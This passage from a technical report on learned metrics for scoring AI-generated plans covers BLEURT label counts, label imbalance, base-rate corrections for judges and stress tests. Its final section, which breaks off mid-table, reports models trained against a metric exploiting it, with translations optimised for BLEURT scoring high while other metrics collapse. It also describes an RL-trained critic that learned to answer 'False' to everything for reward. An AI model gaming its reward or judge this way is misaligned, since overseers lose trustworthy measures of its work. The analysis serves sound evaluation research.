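The effects of labels, synthetic training and model size are easier to separate in translation, where Sellam and colleagues trained four versions of BLEURT, with 12 or 24 layers and with or without the synthetic stage. The test data came from WMT, an annual translation conference that runs a competition for metrics. The table shows the average Kendall's τ with human ratings for translations into English. BERTScore, which is not trained on ratings, used the same 24-layer BERT as the larger BLEURT versions.

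| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings available for training | 5,360 | 9,492 | 147,691 |
| BERTScore | 0.533 | 0.310 | 0.300 |
| 12 layers, ratings only | 0.568 | 0.336 | 0.323 |
| 12 layers, synthetic stage and ratings | 0.610 | 0.349 | 0.336 |
| 24 layers, ratings only | 0.598 | 0.345 | 0.332 |
| 24 layers, synthetic stage and ratings | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

Training on ratings made the largest difference, raising τ for the 24-layer network from 0.533 to 0.598 in 2017. The synthetic stage added another 0.027. Doubling the layers from 12 to 24 added 0.030 without the synthetic stage but only 0.015 with it. The 12-layer network with synthetic training (0.610) scored higher than the 24-layer one without it (0.598).

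These differences are small in practice. A metric with a given τ orders a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of pairs correctly if there are no ties. The 12-layer BLEURT with synthetic training therefore ordered 80.5% of pairs correctly on the 2017 data, and the 24-layer one 81.3%. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from better labels than from a larger network.

The quality of the underlying language model can matter as much as the ratings. When Sellam and colleagues ran BERTScore with RoBERTa instead of BERT, its τ on the 2017 data rose from 0.533 to 0.580, higher than the 0.568 reached by a 12-layer BERT trained on more than 5,000 ratings. For a new project, a newer small model is worth trying as well as the original BLEURT.

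It is uncertain how far these results apply to plans. Scoring a translation mostly requires checking whether two sentences mean the same thing, which a 12-layer network can do fairly well. Whether a plan works can depend on facts that appear in neither text, such as whether a mug is safe in a microwave. Larger language models usually encode more such facts, so size may matter more for plans than it did for translations. The 6.7-billion-parameter similarity metric on *TruthfulQA* is not evidence against this, because its task was also to compare two texts.

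### How many labels are enough?

The 2019 version of BLEURT was fine-tuned on about 27 times as many ratings as the 2017 version, but the extra ratings brought no obvious benefit. When the 24-layer network was fine-tuned on ratings alone, its τ was 12% higher than BERTScore's in 2017 and 11% higher in both 2018 and 2019. The comparison between years is rough because the test sets contain different languages and the 2018 and 2019 ratings were noisier than those in the 2017 test set, which had 15 ratings for each translation.

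The synthetic stage helped most when there were few ratings. For the 12-layer network, it raised τ by 7% on the 2017 data and by 4% on both the 2018 and 2019 data. Sellam and colleagues attribute the difference to the small training set for 2017. The synthetic stage also made BLEURT more robust when most of its training translations were poor.

The best evidence on small numbers of labels comes from WebNLG, the challenge in describing database facts. Sellam and colleagues had 4,677 rated pairs of a description and a reference, and varied the share used for training from none to about half. They compared three starting points:

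| Starting point | Labels needed on WebNLG |
|---|---|
| Plain BERT | About a third of the data, or 1,560 pairs, to beat the older metrics on most tasks |
| BERT with the synthetic stage | 836 pairs to be competitive |
| BERT with the synthetic stage and translation ratings | None to be comparable with BERTScore |

People had to rate even fewer descriptions. Nine systems each described 223 sets of facts, producing 2,007 descriptions, so each description appears in an average of 2.3 pairs, with a different reference each time. If the 836 records are pairs of this kind, they correspond to about 360 rated descriptions. A developer with three reference plans per goal could turn 360 labelled plans into 1,080 training pairs in the same way, though the extra pairs would add less information than new labels.

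Plain BERT had the most trouble predicting ratings of meaning when the test descriptions came from systems that were not in the training set. Even when trained on a third of the data, it trailed the older metrics on those ratings. This case is the most like predicting correctness labels for a new planner, so developers will probably need more labels to judge correctness than to judge style.

A few hundred labels are unlikely to be enough for plans, because a reference plan shows only one of many possible methods. In WebNLG, the reference contains nearly everything a good description should, so the metric only has to check whether the facts are there. Brahman and colleagues used 13,000 labelled plans. They did not publish results for smaller training sets, so 2,000 might have worked nearly as well.

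At the $6 per rating that Chang and colleagues paid, rating 360 plans once each would cost $2,160, while rating 13,000 plans three times each would cost $234,000. Shorter plans would be cheaper to rate.

Developers can find out how many labels they need by buying them in stages. They could train on 200 labelled plans, then 400, then 800, and measure accuracy on the same test plans each time. If accuracy is still rising between 400 and 800, more labels are probably worth the money. The test set has to be large enough to detect the improvement. With 50 test plans, the margin of error is 11 points, which is too wide to reliably detect a rise from 75% to 80%. Using 800 test plans reduces the margin to about 3 points.

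### A case where BLEURT was a poor starting point

BLEURT's extra training does not help with every kind of label. *Naturalness Evaluation of Natural Language Generation in Task-oriented Dialogues using BERT* (2021) used a dataset of 11,353 rated sentences to test how well several models predict a generated sentence's naturalness from the sentence and a reference. BLEURT did worst, while a plain BERT model trained on the ratings did well. The paper suggests that BLEURT had no advantage because its training on synthetic data had taught it to predict other automatic metrics.

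That explanation makes sense, because a sentence can sound natural without resembling the reference. Training a network on similarity may therefore train it to measure the wrong property. The same could be true of commonsense labels, since whether someone can eat a plate or take milk from a closed fridge doesn't depend on the reference plan. Correctness labels are more closely related to the reference, which shows at least one way to reach the goal.

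Developers should therefore train a plain language model on the same labels and compare it with the fine-tuned BLEURT, separately for each type of label. They should also test a version that sees the goal and the plan but no reference. If that version does as well as the others, they can stop paying people to write reference plans.

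## Label imbalance: skewed training data and misleading accuracy

Correct and incorrect plans are seldom equally common. In the rating studies described earlier, the share of generated plans that raters called correct ranged from 18% to 78%. A metric's scores shift towards whichever label dominates its training set, and even a useless metric can have high accuracy if one label dominates the test set. Either problem can occur without the other, and balancing the training set does not make accuracy on a skewed test set easier to interpret.

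### Why scores shift towards the common label

Suppose 150 of 1,000 training plans are correct (labeled 1) and 850 are incorrect (labeled 0). Until the network can tell the plans apart, it gets the lowest squared error by scoring them all 0.15. At that score, each correct plan pulls the output up in proportion to its error of 0.85, and each incorrect plan pulls it down in proportion to its error of 0.15. The pulls cancel because 150 × 0.85 = 850 × 0.15.

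The skew still affects scores after the network has learned to use informative features. Suppose some feature is four times as common among correct plans as among incorrect ones. In a balanced training set, 80% of the plans with this feature would be correct, so the best score for them would be 0.8. In the skewed set, the odds of such a plan being correct are 4 × 150/850 = 0.71, or a probability of 0.41. Skewed training would therefore move these plans from above a threshold of 0.5 to below it.

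Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*, give the general rule. Minimising squared error makes a network model the labels as they are distributed in the training set. If x is the input and y the label, Bayes' rule gives

p_train(y|x) / p_bal(y|x) ∝ p_train(y) / p_bal(y),

where p_bal describes an imaginary set in which every label is equally common. The right-hand side is small for a rare label, so the network underestimates how likely that label is. Ren and colleagues worked on vision tasks such as estimating age from photographs, but the argument does not depend on the kind of input. Switching to cross-entropy would not help, since it is lowest at the same score.

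A score of 0.41 is the right probability if 15% of the plans to be scored are also correct, but it is too low for a planner that gets half its plans right. In this example, the skew doesn't change the order of the plans, because it multiplies every plan's odds by the same number. The order can still be less accurate because 150 correct plans give the network few examples of what a working plan looks like.

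The shift in scores also occurs in real metrics, such as COMET, a learned metric for translation. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that training COMET on only the best-rated 75% of translations raised its scores for a fixed set of test translations, and that training it on only the worst-rated 75% lowered them.

The dialogue study in which BLEURT rated naturalness so poorly had more extreme label imbalance. In *Naturalness Evaluation of Natural Language Generation in Task-oriented Dialogues using BERT*, 41% of the sentences had the top rating of 6, and only 3% had a rating of 2. The fine-tuned BLEURT reached an accuracy of 42%, hardly better than always answering 6. Its F1 score averaged 0.13 over the six ratings, compared with about 0.10 for always answering 6, so the model had learned little more than to give the most common rating. Imbalance alone can't explain the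 poor result, because a plain BERT trained on the same labels reached 85% accuracy and recognised 37 of the 41 test sentences rated 1.

### BLEURT trained on poor translations

Sellam and colleagues tested what happens when a metric is trained on mostly bad outputs and then scores mostly good ones. They divided the translations from the 2017 WMT competition into ten equal bins by human rating, from the worst (B = 1) to the best (B = 10). They kept each training record with probability 1/B^α and each test record with probability 1/(11 − B)^α. A larger skew factor α makes the mismatch more extreme. The last two columns of the table follow from the sampling formula.

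| α | Training records kept, of 5,344 | Expected share from the worst tenth | Expected share from the best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.7% | 20% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 30.3% | 34% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 20.4% | 50% | 2% |
| 3.0 | 11.9% | 84% | 0.1% |

At a training skew of 1.0, BLEURT without the synthetic stage agreed with raters less well than BERTScore did, and from 1.5 it was worse even than sentence-level BLEU. With the synthetic stage, it fell below these untrained metrics only at 3.0. The team measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares rankings and so is unaffected by uniformly low scores. The drop therefore means that BLEURT's ranking got worse, which no change of threshold would repair.

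Increasing the skew in this experiment also shrank the training set. At α = 3.0 only about 636 training records remained, and the sampling formula implies that, on average, fewer than one came from the best tenth. Training on a random sample of 636 records with the full range of ratings would show how much of the drop was due to the smaller training set. The smaller set probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since BLEURT with the synthetic stage was competitive on WebNLG with 836 pairs, but that was a different task.

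Skewing the test set lowered agreement with human ratings for every metric, including those not trained on ratings. Sellam and colleagues mention a common explanation, that telling good translations from bad ones is easier than ranking good ones. A plan metric could have the same difficulty when most of the plans it scores are decent, although a yes/no correctness label would hide some of that difficulty.

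The result is encouraging for developers who start from an older BLEURT checkpoint, but it is weak evidence about BLEURT-20, which was trained without the stage that helped here.

### The same metric at three base rates

Suppose a skewed test set has 1,000 plans, of which raters label 150 correct. A metric accepts 90 of the correct plans (60%) and 34 of the incorrect ones (4%). It rejects the other 816 incorrect plans, so it classifies 90 + 816 = 906 plans correctly, an accuracy of 0.906. Rejecting every plan would give 0.85, so accuracy makes the metric look only slightly better than that, although it finds most of the correct plans and seldom accepts an incorrect one.

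Balanced accuracy gives the two labels equal weight. It is the average of sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of incorrect plans that the metric rejects:

balanced accuracy = (0.60 + 0.96)/2 = 0.78.

Any metric that assigns every plan the same label scores 0.5. Cohen's kappa also corrects for label imbalance. The metric accepts 12.4% of all plans, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.124 + 0.85 × 0.876 = 0.763, and κ = (0.906 − 0.763)/(1 − 0.763) = 0.60.

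The next table applies this metric to planners of different quality, assuming that its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Plans that are correct | Accuracy | Best constant answer | Balanced accuracy | κ | Accepted plans that are correct | Reported share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 73% | 12.4% |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 94% | 32.0% |
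| 85% | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 99% | 51.6% |

Accuracy falls from 0.91 to 0.65 even though the metric has not changed. On the best planner, accepting every plan would be far more accurate than using the metric. The baseline that labels every *TruthfulQA* answer false is useful for the same reason. Any reported accuracy for a plan metric should therefore appear beside the accuracy of giving every plan the same label, using whichever label is more accurate. Kappas, like accuracies, are not comparable between test sets with different base rates.

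Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using balanced accuracy to choose judges for comparing models. They start from Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or 0.56 for the example metric. When the true share of correct plans rises by some amount, the reported share rises by J times that amount. The 50% planner is 35 points better than the 15% planner, but the metric reports a difference of 0.56 × 35 = 19.6 points. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks metrics in the same order as J.

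In one case from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of 1,000 outputs broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless outputs, while another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher accuracy (0.90 versus 0.85) and a higher F1, but the first had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 versus 0.75). Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that was best at ranking five models in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

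Balanced accuracy can still favor the less useful judge, because it doesn't account for sampling noise. In another of their cases, with a base rate of 20%, judge A flags 25% of the true cases and 2.5% of the others, while judge B flags 20% of the true cases and none of the others. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 to 0.60. If the true rate rises from 20% to 30%, A's reported rate rises from 7.0% to 9.25%, and B's from 4% to 6%. B's change is slightly smaller but easier to detect, since rates closer to zero vary less from sample to sample. A would need about a quarter more outputs than B to detect the rise with the same confidence.

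The choice of measure also depends on the task. A developer who filters plans before users see them cares mostly about the share of accepted plans that are correct, which balanced accuracy doesn't measure. Other tests of agreement also need adjusting for skewed labels, and *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) includes a version of its test for this case.

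A skewed test set also has few examples of the rare label, which makes the sensitivity estimate less precise. With 150 correct plans, the 60% sensitivity estimate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A test set of 50 plans, as in the earlier example with six planners, would contain seven or eight correct plans at this base rate, and the margin would be about 35 points.

### Correcting the reported share of correct plans

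The metric's error rates make it possible to work back from the reported share to the true one. If θ is the true share of correct plans, the reported share p is

p = 0.60θ + 0.04(1 − θ) = 0.04 + 0.56θ,

and therefore

θ = (p − 0.04)/0.56.

For the first planner this gives (0.124 − 0.04)/0.56 = 0.15, and for the second (0.32 − 0.04)/0.56 = 0.50, which are the true base rates. The general formula takes the share of all plans that the metric accepts, subtracts the share of incorrect plans that it accepts, and divides by J. Epidemiologists know it as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

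*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same correction for prompted judges. It shows that an uncorrected score is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. For the example metric, the score changes from too high to too low when 0.04/(0.04 + 0.40), or 9.1%, of a planner's plans are correct. Above that level, the metric underestimates the planner, and the error grows as planners improve.

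Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. In their simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones, the 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the uncorrected score almost never did, except near the crossover. When they used GPT-4.1-mini to judge chatbot answers, the correction reduced the average error for all six models they tested.

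By the formula of Lee and colleagues, the corrected estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points if the developer estimates the error rates from the 1,000 labelled plans and then applies the metric to 1,000 unlabelled plans from the second planner. Nearly two thirds of the variance comes from estimating sensitivity on only 150 correct plans. If the labelled set had contained 500 correct and 500 incorrect plans, the margin would have been about 7 points.

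The correction can also fail when the reported rate is very high or very low. If the example metric reported 3% correct, the formula would give −1.8%, which a developer can only read as "close to zero". *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for users, describes a judge that reported no failures in a batch. If such a judge never raises a false alarm, the formula gives a failure rate of zero whether the judge catches nearly all failures or hardly any, so only human labels can show what it missed.

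### When the error rates do not carry over

The correction assumes that the metric makes the same kinds of error at the same rates on the new planner's plans. It remains accurate if only the base rate changes, but not if sensitivity or specificity changes. Suppose the better planner's mistakes are harder to spot, so that the metric accepts 14% of its incorrect plans instead of 4%. The reported share is then 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.37, and the corrected share is 59%, although the true share is 50%. If instead the planner uses unfamiliar methods, such as the microwave in the tea example, and sensitivity falls to 45%, the reported share is 24.5% and the corrected share is 37%. In both cases, dividing by 0.56 nearly doubles the shift in the reported share caused by the changed error rate.

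*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail with real data. Two judges graded answers by two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy on biology was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
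|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

With shared error rates, the correction made the comparison worse, and the confidence intervals lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so no single pair of error rates was right for both. Estimating the rates separately avoided this false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful, from −64 to +53 points for Mistral Large. On mathematics, where the judges' J values were higher and more alike, the correction with shared rates still found a clear difference between two models that were practically tied.

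Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval, before using shared error rates. This would require a developer of a plan metric to label some plans from every new planner. Without those labels, the corrected figure is a guess, because nobody has tested the metric on that planner. It is still worth reporting beside the raw figure, because the raw figure is right only if the metric makes no errors or its two kinds of error cancel out.

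### Remedies for a skewed training set

Moving the threshold is the simplest remedy because it needs no new training. If the scores are accurate probabilities, balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold equals the base rate of correct plans in the training set. In the example, that rate is 0.15, so the plan that scored 0.41 would pass. Any plan that scores above the base rate has features that are more common among correct plans than among incorrect ones. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) compared moving the threshold with dropping examples of the common label, using tabular data instead of text. Moving the threshold gave slightly higher balanced accuracy and reduced accuracy on the common label much less.

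Scores are seldom perfect probabilities, so Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold with the highest J on labelled data kept separate from the test set. A threshold as low as 0.15 would be a poor choice for a filter because it would accept plans with only a one-in-six chance of working.

Reweighting changes the training instead. In the example, each correct plan would count 850/150 ≈ 5.7 times as much as an incorrect one, giving both labels the same total weight. Including each correct plan 5.7 times on average has much the same effect. The best comparison on text is *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* by Chen, Su and colleagues (2026). They trained BERT to recognise sentences in medical case reports that describe a drug's side effect. About one sentence in eleven described one. After each kind of training, they tuned the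 threshold for F1, and they averaged the results of five runs. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from their published sensitivities and specificities, and the last column measures how well the scores rank the sentences, regardless of the threshold.

| Training | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.743 | 0.84 | 0.800 |
| Dropping common examples | 0.720 | 0.86 | 0.727 |
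| Repeating rare examples | 0.780 | 0.87 | 0.783 |
| Reweighting | 0.758 | 0.88 | 0.810 |
| Optimising F1 directly | 0.781 | 0.88 | 0.737 |

Reweighting is the only remedy that improved all three measures, but its gains in F1 and ranking are smaller than the variation between runs. Optimising F1 directly gave the highest F1 but a clearly worse ranking, so it would suit a metric used only for yes-or-no decisions, not one used to pick the best of several plans. No remedy helped an older type of network trained from scratch on the same sentences.

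In a simple artificial regression problem, Ren and colleagues found that the errors from reweighting grew as the labels became more skewed. Predictions from a model trained with their own loss function, which builds the training distribution into the squared error, stayed close to the true line. Reweighting also raises every score, so a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance that the plan is correct only if about half of the plans being scored are correct.

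Dropping common examples is hard to recommend when people have been paid to label them. Balancing the 1,000 plans this way would discard 700 labels. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a reward model (a network that scores a language model's answers during training) trained on yes/no judgements about many separate principles. Balancing the judgements for each principle discarded slightly more than half the data, and the model's score fell from 83.6 to 81.5 on one benchmark and stayed at 76.3 on another. Mild trimming may do no harm, or may even help. Mittal, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Faithfulness Using the Longest Supported Subsequence*, removed 2,000 of the most common cases from about 12,000 training examples and report that their model improved.

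Balance seems to matter more for critics trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out a verdict and receives a reward if it is right. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), about 75% of the training solutions to mathematics problems were wrong. The model soon tended to answer "False" to everything, which earned the reward about three times out of four. Training on balanced data was stable. A network trained with squared error should be less prone to this collapse, because any movement of its score toward the target lowers the loss.

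Repeating rare examples adds no information, and the gains can be tiny. In *Athena* (2025), 79% of the labelled steps in solutions to visual mathematics problems were good. Including each solution with errors two or five times in the training data raised accuracy from 74.8% to 75.2%, and including each ten times gave 74.9%.

Adding new examples of the rare label is more promising. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trained a verifier for mathematical proofs. Extra labelled proofs, most of them invalid, made it better at rejecting invalid proofs, with a specificity of 79.8%, but it accepted fewer valid ones. Adding proofs known to be correct brought sensitivity back up to 81.4% and gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity up to that point. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size.

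At a base rate of 15%, raters would have to label about 3,300 randomly chosen plans to find 500 correct ones. Because 73% of the plans that the example metric accepts are correct, raters could find 500 by labelling only about 690 accepted plans. But the new labels would then leave out the 40% of correct plans that the metric rejects, probably including those with unusual methods. Adding a random sample of rejected plans would find some of them.

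Taking the correct plans from a strong planner and the incorrect ones from a weak planner would be even easier, but the network could then learn the planners' styles instead of what makes a plan work. Each planner should contribute plans with both labels, ideally for the same goals. As planners improve, "incorrect" will increasingly be the rare label, and commonsense failures will probably be even rarer, so developers will have to search for failures instead.

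None of this selection should be applied to the test set. If raters label mostly plans that the metric accepts, measured sensitivity will be too high and measured specificity too low, so the correction for the base rate will also be wrong. A random sample from each planner avoids this, even though most of its labels will be in the majority class.

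## Stress tests: new planners, small edits and optimisation against the metric

A metric that agrees with raters on one test set may not agree with them on another. A stress test changes one thing, such as the planner, the wording of a step or how the score is used, and checks whether the metric still agrees with the raters. Most of the tests below use translations, and only the object-swap test uses plans.

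### When the planner or the subject changes

Domain drift occurs when the subject of the texts changes, for example when a metric trained on household plans scores plans for filing taxes. Quality drift occurs when the outputs are better than those in the training set. A new planner often brings both quality drift and a new style. GPT-judge did well on unfamiliar model families, but its training data contained all the questions, so it was not tested on domain drift.

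Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, measured domain drift directly. Learned translation metrics get most of their training ratings from the WMT competitions, which cover subjects such as news and online shopping. The team had language experts mark the errors in about 25,000 translated passages from biomedical abstracts, then used Kendall's τ to compare each metric's agreement with raters on WMT and biomedical text. Because τ also depends on how hard the translations are to rank, they used the average of three overlap metrics, which have no training data, as a baseline.

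| Metric | τ, WMT subjects | τ, biomedical | Lead over overlap, WMT | Lead over overlap, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three overlap metrics | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| COMET (best version on biomedical text) | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

BLEURT lost more than half of its agreement with raters and fell below the overlap metrics. COMET lost part of its lead but was still the best metric on biomedical text. The biomedical passages differed from the WMT ones in their errors as well as their subject. Raters found no error in 72% of the biomedical passages, compared with 45% of the WMT ones, though the errors they did find were more serious.

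Training COMET's underlying language model further on medical text did not help COMET, although the same step improved BERTScore. Adding 1,000 biomedical judgements to COMET's training did help, raising its τ from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. A developer who moves a plan metric to a new kind of goal should therefore expect to need some new judgements, but the first thousand may bring most of the benefit.

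The evidence on quality drift is more encouraging, at least for comparing whole systems. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports a WMT test of whether metrics can still judge translations now that language models write many of them. Learned metrics still did well. BLEURT-20, which was trained on human ratings from 2015 to 2019, had an average agreement of 0.686 on translations from systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, compared with 0.617 for BERTScore and 0.589 for BLEU. Neural metrics also did better than overlap metrics on all four kinds of text tested: news, fiction, speech and social media.

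The metrics failed to distinguish between single translations, which those averages don't show. From English into Spanish, GPT-4's translations had an average error score of 0.12, or about one minor error in every eight passages. For this language pair, the organisers measured how often each metric ranked two translations of the same passage as the raters did, counting ties. All 26 metrics scored between 0.680 and 0.689. One was a control that received only the reference, so it gave every translation of a passage the same score and reached 0.680 by calling every pair a tie. BLEURT-20 scored 0.681, almost no improvement on the control, because raters saw no difference in about 68% of the pairs.

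As planners improve, plan metrics will have the same problem. If 90% of plans are correct, two plans chosen at random have the same label 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The constant-answer baseline is therefore as necessary for ranking pairs as for accuracy.

Learned metrics did less well in the 2025 competition. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that the three best metrics on single passages were YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which compare embeddings, and chrF, which counts shared character sequences. None of them is trained on ratings. The margins were small, with YiSi-1 ranking 55.8% of pairs as the raters did and COMET-22 53.9%. But the same COMET-22 checkpoint went from leading BERTScore by 0.07 in overall agreement in 2024 to trailing it by 0.04 in 2025.

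Lavie and colleagues could not determine the cause. The organisers had deliberately chosen difficult texts, the passages were longer, and the competition covered 16 language pairs instead of three. Changing the way they measured system-level agreement made almost no difference. BLEURT was not among the 2025 metrics, so the result is not direct evidence about it.

A control metric in both competitions shows one way a learned metric can be fragile. It received only the translation, without the source or the reference, so its scores could depend only on qualities of the text itself, such as fluency. Its average agreement was 0.650 in 2024, higher than BERTScore's, but 0.533 in 2025, far below BERTScore's 0.662. Scoring texts by how they read can work well until the systems that write them change, and a plan metric could learn to score plans in the same way.

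### When the text changes slightly

A minimal edit changes one detail of a text, so any change in the score must come from that detail. Negation is a useful test because a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving nearly all of its words unchanged. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) gives an example in which BLEURT-20 scored a negated paraphrase of the reference at 0.67.

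To correct this, they built a training set of 68,780 sentence pairs. In half of them the second sentence contradicts the first, usually through a negation or an antonym, and in the other half it is a paraphrase. The target score was 0 for contradictions and 1 for paraphrases. They added about 9,000 rated translations to preserve the model's performance on its original task, then fine-tuned BLEURT's tiny test checkpoint for only 500 steps to produce NegBLEURT.

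The next table shows how far each metric's score fell, relative to its usual range, when a program damaged a good translation.

| Damage | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Word replaced by its antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Verb removed | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Two words swapped | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| All words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 |

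NegBLEURT is very sensitive to negation but hardly at all to word order. The insensitivity to order was probably there before fine-tuning. On another benchmark, Anschütz and colleagues found that NegBLEURT detected negation much better than its BLEURT base but performed about the same on dropped, repeated and swapped words. Comparing NegBLEURT with BLEURT-20 cannot show that fine-tuning removed sensitivity to order, because BLEURT-20 is a different and much larger model than the one they fine-tuned.

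The choice of examples mattered as well as their number. Removing the largest source of contradictions (53,747 pairs) lowered sensitivity to negation from 0.93 to 0.35. Removing a set of only 281 carefully written pairs lowered it to 0.74, while removing another set of 399 raised it to 1.02, which Anschütz and colleagues suspect is because that set contained other kinds of contradictions. A few hundred well-chosen edits might therefore noticeably affect a plan metric too, though nobody has shown this.

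Steps in the wrong order are a more common problem in plans than stray negations. The synthetic sentences in *MISMATCH* include pairs with two events reversed, such as a suspect who goes to prison and is then arrested. This error correlated positively with most automatic metrics, meaning that sentences with reversed events tended to score higher than the rest of the set, most of which had other kinds of error.

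Omissions look easier to detect. In *Impact of Enriched Meaning Representations for Language Generation in Dialogue Tasks*, Vázquez and Torres (2026) used GPT-2 to turn lists of facts into sentences, and scored the sentences with BLEURT and an embedding-based metric. They concluded that metrics trained on human ratings can detect omissions that embedding metrics often miss. But every missing fact is an error in that task, whereas a plan can leave out a step that everybody would do anyway.

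The object-swap test by Brienza and colleagues, described earlier, does use plans. Swapping objects lowered PG2S for all six plans, to zero for three of them, while KAS barely changed in some cases, falling in one from 0.30 to 0.26.

But the test shows only that PG2S scores can reveal a swap when the intact plan's score is available for comparison. One intact plan scored 0.167, the same as another plan with two wrong objects, so a developer who saw only the scores could not have told which plan was damaged. The test also had no harmless swaps, such as "mug" for "cup", so a metric that penalised every change of noun would have passed. Raters did not label the edited plans either.

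A better test pairs every harmful edit with a harmless one of about the same size. The table shows such pairs for the reference plan for making tea.

| Type of edit | Should lower the score | Should not lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Pour the water before boiling it (candidate C) | Put the tea bag in the cup first |
| Omission | Leave out boiling the water | Write "Boil the water" without "in the kettle" |
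| Object | Fill the toaster with water | Use a mug throughout instead of a cup |
| Quantity | Wait three hours | Wait four minutes |
| Negation | "Do not boil the water" | "Do not forget to boil the water" |

The measure is the share of rows in which the working plan scores higher than the broken one, and guessing would give 50%. Word overlap helps little because the two plans in each row have nearly the same words. A metric trained on correctness labels should certainly catch the error in C.

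Candidate D never fills the kettle. The question the raters answered determines whether its score should fall, so the developer has to decide whether to expect a drop before running the test.

### When the metric becomes the target

A developer may also use the metric to improve plans. The simplest way is selection, in which the planner writes several plans for a goal and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. The developer can also train the planner to write high-scoring plans more often.

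Ordinary errors in the metric make selection less useful but not harmful. Suppose plan quality and the metric's score are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. On average, the best-scoring of 16 plans will be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in score, but only 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 above it in quality.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose 1% of a planner's plans don't work but contain a flaw that makes the metric score them above all others. If the program keeps the highest-scoring of n plans, the chance that it keeps a flawed one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for 16 plans and 63% for 100. Yet the flaw could lower the metric's accuracy on a random sample by only one percentage point, and a test set of 50 plans would have a 61% chance of including no flawed plans.

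Mild filtering does much less damage. The critic Brahman and colleagues used kept 41% of a large pool, which would raise the share of such flawed plans only from 1% to about 2.4%. Training can do far more damage because each round starts from the planner the last round produced. If every round doubles the odds of the flaw, the share of flawed plans grows from 1% to 91% in ten rounds.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, observed this kind of growth in translation. They first trained translation models in the usual way, then trained them further against one metric at a time. For each source sentence x, the model proposed 12 translations, and the metric compared each translation ŷ with the reference y. Training then minimised the expected loss

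R = Σ P(ŷ | x) Δ(ŷ, y),

where P is the model's probability for a translation and Δ is lower when the metric's score is higher. This moves probability towards translations that score better than the others. The table shows how the scores changed for English to German, measured at the point where the target metric was highest.

| Trained against | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
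| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | +1% | +5% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |

(A fall of more than 100% means that the score became negative.)

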